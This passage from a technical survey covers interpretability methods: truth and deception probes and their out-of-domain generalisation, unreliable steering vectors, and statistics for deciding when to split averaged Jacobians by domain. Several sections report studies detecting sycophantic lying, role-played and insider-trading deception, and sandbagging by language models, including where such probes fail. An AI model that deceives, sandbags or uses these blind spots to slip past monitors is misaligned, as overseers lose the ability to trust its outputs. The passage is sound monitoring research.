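The evidence roughly fits this picture. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially. A more complex classifier with 16 specialised parts did no better. They also used labels from the seventh task to find the best combination of the other six directions, but it still performed worse than that task's own probe. This shows that each task's direction has a component the others lack, but it doesn't rule out a shared component. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that a universal direction may exist. According to Ying and colleagues, that study's probes lost about 25%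 of their accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset, but generalised well when trained on more than 40.

Ying and colleagues propose that models have both general and specific truth directions. They built datasets of five kinds of truth, including logical truths and facts about fictional worlds, and a probe trained on any one worked well on the others. But the probes barely beat chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

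A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one of them. That is good evidence that a shared direction exists. But because the training data included the kinds of lie on which the other probes had failed, the result doesn't show that a probe trained on many domains would detect a kind of lie it has never seen. The researchers warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

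The general direction also did little to make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues separated it from directions that work in only one domain, then adjusted Llama-3.1-8B along each while it answered factual questions. The domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.05 on a natural-log scale, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small. The general direction had to cover sycophancy as well as facts, which may explain why it did worse on a test of facts alone.

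Tests on new domains can easily be too lenient. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model, and it transferred perfectly between all three. But each domain had only 12 facts, and all of them used the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests that were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. A 99-point drop leaves accuracy near zero, which is worse than guessing, so some probes must have had a reversed direction or a badly placed threshold.

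Sometimes the training data contain a direction that transfers to new domains, but the training labels aren't enough to identify it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other deception datasets. The AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider-trading tests and 0.61 on *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. They then limited the probe to between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions with the most variance in the role-play activations, choosing the ones that worked best on the new domain. They still learned the weights from role-play data, but the AUC rose to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading test and 0.83 on sandbagging.

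That procedure uses labels from the new domain, which a real monitor wouldn't have. As an alternative, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read examples from each direction and judge which directions were likely to generalise. This raised the same two scores to 0.88 and 0.66. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most seemed to correspond to surface features of the role-play scenarios, though the researchers didn't test this by changing the activations.

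More data can thus help by breaking a misleading correlation, even if the new examples are almost the same as the old ones. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to their "larger than" statements, the probes became more accurate on unrelated topics such as Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, however, better prediction again didn't bring more influence over the output. The effect of the difference-of-means direction on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

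### Steering vectors that reverse

Researchers often use a difference of means as a *steering vector*. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and for the other answer, then averaged the differences across questions to get the vector v. They added λ·v to the activations for new questions, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5, and measured how quickly the score of the desired answer rose relative to the other as λ increased.

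For small λ, the effect on a question x is approximately

λ · v·∇f(x)

where f is the difference between the two answers' scores. So v is an average over the training questions, but its effect depends on the gradient at each new one. As with a step along an average gradient, the effect can be positive on average and still backfire on many questions.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern in many of their 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For several behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions. This depended partly on whether the desired answer was option A or B, or "Yes" or "No". The researchers had randomised both features in the training data, so they should have cancelled out of v, but the model's response to v still depended on them. Balancing the data can therefore remove a confounding feature from an averaged direction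 without making the network respond to that direction in the same way everywhere.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later confirmed the problem in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Vectors trained with different kinds of prompt all increased the desired behaviour on average but had the opposite effect on 29–43% of questions. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, they had the opposite effect on about half.

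Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked across 36 datasets for signs that steering would be unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Seven types of training prompt gave vectors with clearly different directions but similar performance, so changing the prompt did not help. Braun attributes the unreliability to behaviours that one straight direction is too simple to represent.

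These warning signs are useful because researchers can compute them before steering. However, they only correlate with success, and they describe the activations rather than the network's response to them. Two questions could have identical activation differences but opposite slopes along v. Detecting this requires computing the gradient at each question, or adding the vector and measuring the result.

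## Deciding when to split an average

Fitting a separate readout for each domain can avoid some of the problems of averaging, but it leaves less data for each readout. Whether to split depends on how much the domains differ and how noisy the local explanations are within each domain.

### Variation within and between domains

Suppose a share πₖ of the inputs comes from domain k, where a slope has mean mₖ and variance σₖ². If m is the overall mean, the total variance of the slope is

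Σ πₖσₖ² + Σ πₖ(mₖ − m)²

The first sum is the variance within domains, and the second is the variance between domain means. The formula also works for whole Jacobians if you sum the squared differences over all entries.

Splitting an average slope by domain removes only the variance between domains. In an even mix of domains A and B, the slope of x₁·x₂ in x₁ is +1 throughout A and −1 throughout B. All of its variance lies between domains, so splitting gives the right slope at every input. The slope of (x₁² + x₂²)/2 in x₁ also has mean 0 and variance 1, but all of its variance lies within domains, so the average slope is still 0 in each domain after splitting.

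With real data, the between-domain share of the variance is rarely zero, even if the domains are identical. If N independent inputs come from K identical domains, this share averages (K − 1)/(N − 1) by chance. That is about 2% for the 768 Jacobians that Ostrow and colleagues computed from 16 datasets. But each text supplied eight of the Jacobians, and these may resemble each other. If the eight were identical, the chance share would be 16%, so it is safer to use the number of texts as N.

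Mean slopes can have opposite signs in two domains even when little of the total variance lies between domains. For example, if the mean slope is +1 in a domain with 99% of the inputs and −1 in a domain with the other 1%, and the variance within each domain is 1, the between-domain share is less than 4%. The distance of each domain's mean from the pooled mean therefore needs checking too.

### Refits and interventions

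The following procedure tests whether a global readout is adequate for a set of known domains.

1. Choose the domains before looking at any results, and set aside some texts from each.
2. Fit one readout on the remaining texts from all domains together.
3. Divide each domain's remaining texts into two sets with no text in common, and fit a readout on each set. Use the same number and length of texts throughout, because smaller samples give noisier readouts.
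4. Apply every readout to the same activations. Compare the disagreement between domains with the disagreement between two readouts from the same domain.
5. Change the activations on the texts set aside in step 1, and check which readout best predicts the model's response.

He and colleagues made the comparison in step 4 for English and Chinese lenses, and found that the lenses disagreed far more between languages than within them. At the speed they report for Qwen3.5-9B, fitting two lenses per language, each on 100 texts, would take about 44 hours on one graphics processor.

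The two refits also give an estimate of the real difference that sampling noise does not inflate on average. Let A₁ and A₂ be the two readouts from domain A, and B₁ and B₂ those from domain B. Sampling noise makes the squared size of A₁ − B₁ positive even when the domains are identical. Multiplying the matching entries of A₁ − B₁ and A₂ − B₂ and adding up the products avoids this bias, because the errors in the two differences are independent and cancel on average. The expected result is the squared distance between the true readouts. A result near or below zero means the samples show no clear difference.

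Step 5 matters because two readouts can have different top words while predicting nearly the same effects. In the London example, the English and Chinese lenses rank different words first, but a lens fitted on an even mix of texts is wrong by only 1 for either word in either language. For a small step δ, the test compares the predicted change, J·δ, with the measured change in the model's final vector. Anyone planning larger changes, such as swapping one concept for another, should test changes of that size.

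A pooled readout may still work when specialised readouts disagree. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) fitted linear readouts at the middle layer of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The readout fitted on prose had an acceptance rate of 0.663 on prose but only 0.165 on code. Yet a readout fitted on three corpora came within about two percentage points of each specialist on that specialist's kind of text, though it was fitted on three times as much data as each specialist.

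That result may not carry over to averaged Jacobians. If activations vary along one direction in prose and another in code, a regression can correctly estimate the response to each direction from the corpus where activations vary along it. An average Jacobian averages the prose and code responses to both directions, including each corpus's response to the direction along which its activations rarely vary.

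### When a domain's own average is better

Suppose a domain supplies n of the N inputs, and the slope has variance σ² within every domain. Let D be the distance between the domain's true mean and the true pooled mean. Averaging the domain's own inputs gives an unbiased estimate of its mean, with an expected squared error of σ²/n. Averaging all N inputs gives an estimate that is wrong by D but less noisy, with an expected squared error of D² + σ²/N. The domain's own average is better when

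D² > σ²(1/n − 1/N)

For σ² = 4, N = 1000 and n = 50, the right-hand side is 4 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.076, so the threshold distance is about 0.28. The threshold falls as the domain gets larger.

| Inputs from the domain (of 1,000) | Threshold for D |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.06 |

In practice, D is unknown, and the distance between the two observed averages tends to overstate it. Sampling noise adds σ²(1/n − 1/N) to the squared distance on average, which equals the threshold. With 50 inputs, an observed distance of 0.28 is therefore typical even when D is zero. A better rule is to subtract the expected noise first, which means splitting when the observed squared distance is more than twice the threshold, or here when the observed distance is above 0.39. If the averages are roughly Gaussian, a domain with no real difference still exceeds this cutoff about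 16% of the time.

For a Jacobian, σ² and D² are sums over millions of entries, so noise in unimportant entries can hide a real difference in a few important ones. It may be better to apply the rule to a single quantity of interest, such as one direction's effect on one word's score.

### Partial pooling

Near the threshold, a compromise does better than either average. *Partial pooling* gives the domain's own average a weight w and the pooled average a weight 1 − w. If the pooled average has little noise, the expected squared error is

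w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²D²

which is smallest when w = D²/(D² + σ²/n). Since D is unknown, statisticians replace D² with τ², the variance of the true domain means. They can estimate τ² from all the domains together, by subtracting the expected noise from the observed spread of the domain averages.

Suppose τ² is 0.08 and σ² is still 4. For a domain with 50 inputs, σ²/n is also 0.08, so w is ½. The expected squared error for a typical domain is 0.04, half of what either average would give alone. With 10 inputs, w falls to 0.17, and with 500 it rises to 0.91.

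Partial pooling works well for typical domains but can hide an unusual one. Suppose 19 domains have a slope of +1 and one has a slope of −1, with five inputs from each. The pooled mean is 0.9, τ² is 0.19 and σ²/n is 0.8, so w, the weight on a domain's own mean, is about 0.19. The estimate for the reversed domain averages +0.54, which has the wrong sign. If a reversal in one domain would matter, that domain needs more data.

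### Differences that splitting creates

A difference between two labelled domains can come from another grouping that nobody labelled. Suppose a slope is +1 on shopping pages and −1 on news pages in both English and Chinese. If 80% of the English pages and 40% of the Chinese pages are shopping pages, the mean slopes are 0.6 and −0.2, which looks like a difference between languages. Refitting within each language won't reveal the mistake, because every English sample has the same excess of shopping pages. Comparing English and Chinese pages on the same topic would show that their slopes are equal.

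When there are no labels, researchers often group inputs by their local explanations, for example by clustering relevance maps. This guarantees that the groups' explanations differ, even if the inputs contain no real groups. For example, if slopes follow a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, splitting them at the median gives two halves with mean slopes of about +0.8 and −0.8, and about 64% of the variance lies between the halves. Sorting new inputs by slope with the same rule would produce the same difference, so it can't show whether the groups are real. A fair test groups new inputs by something other than their slopes, such as the language or topic of the text, and then compares the slopes between groups.

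Trying many splits makes it more likely that one will look meaningful by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. One remedy is to search for splits in half the data and test only the best one in the other half. Another is to shuffle the domain labels among the texts many times, repeat the whole search after each shuffle, and count how often the best split looks at least as good as the one found in the real data.

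### A separate explanation for each input

Another option is to compute a separate linear map for every input instead of averaging over texts. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this with a *detached Jacobian*. Multiplying a text's input vectors by this Jacobian gives almost exactly the model's output vector. Like the R-lens, the method holds the rescaling number and the curved part of each activation function constant during differentiation. It also holds the attention pattern constant.

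One example is the activation function x·s(x), where s is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At x = 2, s is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding s constant gives a detached slope of 0.88, and multiplying that by 2 gives the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18. But if x increases slightly, the output rises at the rate of 1.09, so the detached slope underestimates the effect of small changes. It also gives the wrong output at other inputs. At x = 1 it predicts 0.88, while the true output is 0.73.

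Golden tested the method on six families of open models. In the examples measured, the typical error was about one millionth of the output with 32-bit numbers and one thousandth with 16-bit numbers. The map holds only for the text used to compute it, and Golden notes that it would be extremely different even for a nearby input.

Exact reproduction of an output is limited evidence about how the model computed it, because infinitely many matrices turn a given input x into a given output y. One of them, y·xᵀ/‖x‖², works for any function and contains no information about how the function produced y. Golden's map is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its strongest directions in later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the map for "The Golden Gate"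 and used it to alter the activations for "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the map contains usable information about the concept, although there are few published examples.

Jacobian Scopes show only which input tokens influenced one prediction. Besides the version for a single word's score, Liu and colleagues offer two that need no target word. *Fisher Scope* finds the direction in which moving the final vector most changes the output probabilities as a whole, then measures how strongly each input token can push the vector that way. *Temperature Scope* measures how strongly each token can change the final vector's length, which controls how confident the prediction is. Each takes one backward pass. The scores are lengths, which can't be negative, so they don't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

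Liu and colleagues tested these scores by replacing the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories and one of translations. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, lost in one, and was inconclusive in the other. The gains were often small. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on the stories, the combined score was 1.17 for the best Scopes, 1.12 for the best older method and 0.23 for random tokens. Zeros are unusual inputs for a language model, so part of the fall may come from the replacement itself.

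### A few local models

A small set of linear models is an option between one average and a separate linear model for every input. *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) fits a linear model for each case and at the same time places the cases on a two-dimensional map. It fits each model to its own case and, to a lesser degree, to the cases near it on the map. Cases that similar models fit well therefore end up close together.

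The simplest SLISEMAP example is a function that returns the largest of three inputs drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. The average gradient is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is wrong everywhere because the output always equals one of the inputs. SLISEMAP finds three clusters, one for each input that can be the largest. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, roughly four linear models were enough.

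On Boston house price data, the method also showed that the amount of industry in an area had a weak positive effect in most clusters but a strong negative effect in a cluster of areas with a lot of industry.

The user has to choose how widely the map spreads the cases. If the cases are too close together, they all get nearly the same model, as with a global average. If they are too far apart, each model fits a single case and its noise. Splitting by domain involves the same trade-off.

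The table compares SLISEMAP with a global model, which is one linear model for all cases. Error is the mean squared difference from the original model's prediction, on a log-odds scale for spam and particle collisions. Coverage is the average share of all cases that a single local model predicts to within a set tolerance. Björklund and colleagues chose the tolerance so that the global model covers 30% of cases.

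| Data | SLISEMAP error | Global model error | SLISEMAP coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.00 | 0.11 | 35% |
| Air quality | 0.00 | 0.08 | 26% |
| Spam emails | 0.21 | 3.10 | 23% |
| Particle collisions | 0.05 | 1.19 | 28% |

The local models have much lower errors than the global model, but these errors measure how well each local model predicts the case it was made for. The coverage figures show that a typical local model is no more general than the global one. With its usual settings, LIME had an error of 3.08 on spam even at the case being explained, which is a reason to check that local explanations are accurate before averaging them.

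*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts from several hundred local models and keeps only a few. It repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the set, measured by the average error, the number of cases predicted to within a tolerance, or both. It assigns each case to the model in the set that predicts it best. Finding the best possible set is too slow in general, but this step-by-step search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

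They tested it on 12 datasets with several explanation methods. In most, about five models predicted new cases nearly as well as the original 500, or better, and adding more helped little. Like the SLISEMAP examples, these results suggest that many local explanations are redundant, at least for tabular data and small images. Neither paper tests language models.

On census data about income, a single global linear model had a lower error on new cases than even the full set of local models, though the global model predicted only about 60% of cases to within the tolerance. This is probably because each new case is predicted with the local model assigned to the most similar known case, which may be the wrong one even when the set contains a good model for the new case.

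### Matching the method to the question

An average is the right tool for estimating the effect of a small change across a population, provided that the sample has the same mix of domains as the population. Keeping the domain averages as well makes it possible to adjust for a different mix without computing new gradients. In the product example, changing the mix from 90/10 to 60/40 lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.2. An average also suits questions about a model's general tendencies.

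Auditing one transcript means finding out what the model did in that context, which requires the exact Jacobian or an attribution for that text. The averaged lens is often better for identifying a hidden concept, so an auditor could use it to find candidates and then compute their effects with the exact Jacobian. The auditor could then test whether a concept affected the answer by removing it from the activations or editing the relevant words in the transcript.

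A researcher can search for an unknown subgroup by clustering local explanations or choosing a small set of local models, then examining the cases that none of them predicts well. A group that makes up 1% of the data adds little to the average error, so a set of five models may not cover it. The sample must also be large enough to include the group. A random sample of 500 inputs has a 99% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, but only a 39% chance if the group makes up 0.1%. A few members aren't enough to estimate the group's average reliably, so the next step is to collect more inputs of that kind and test them separately.
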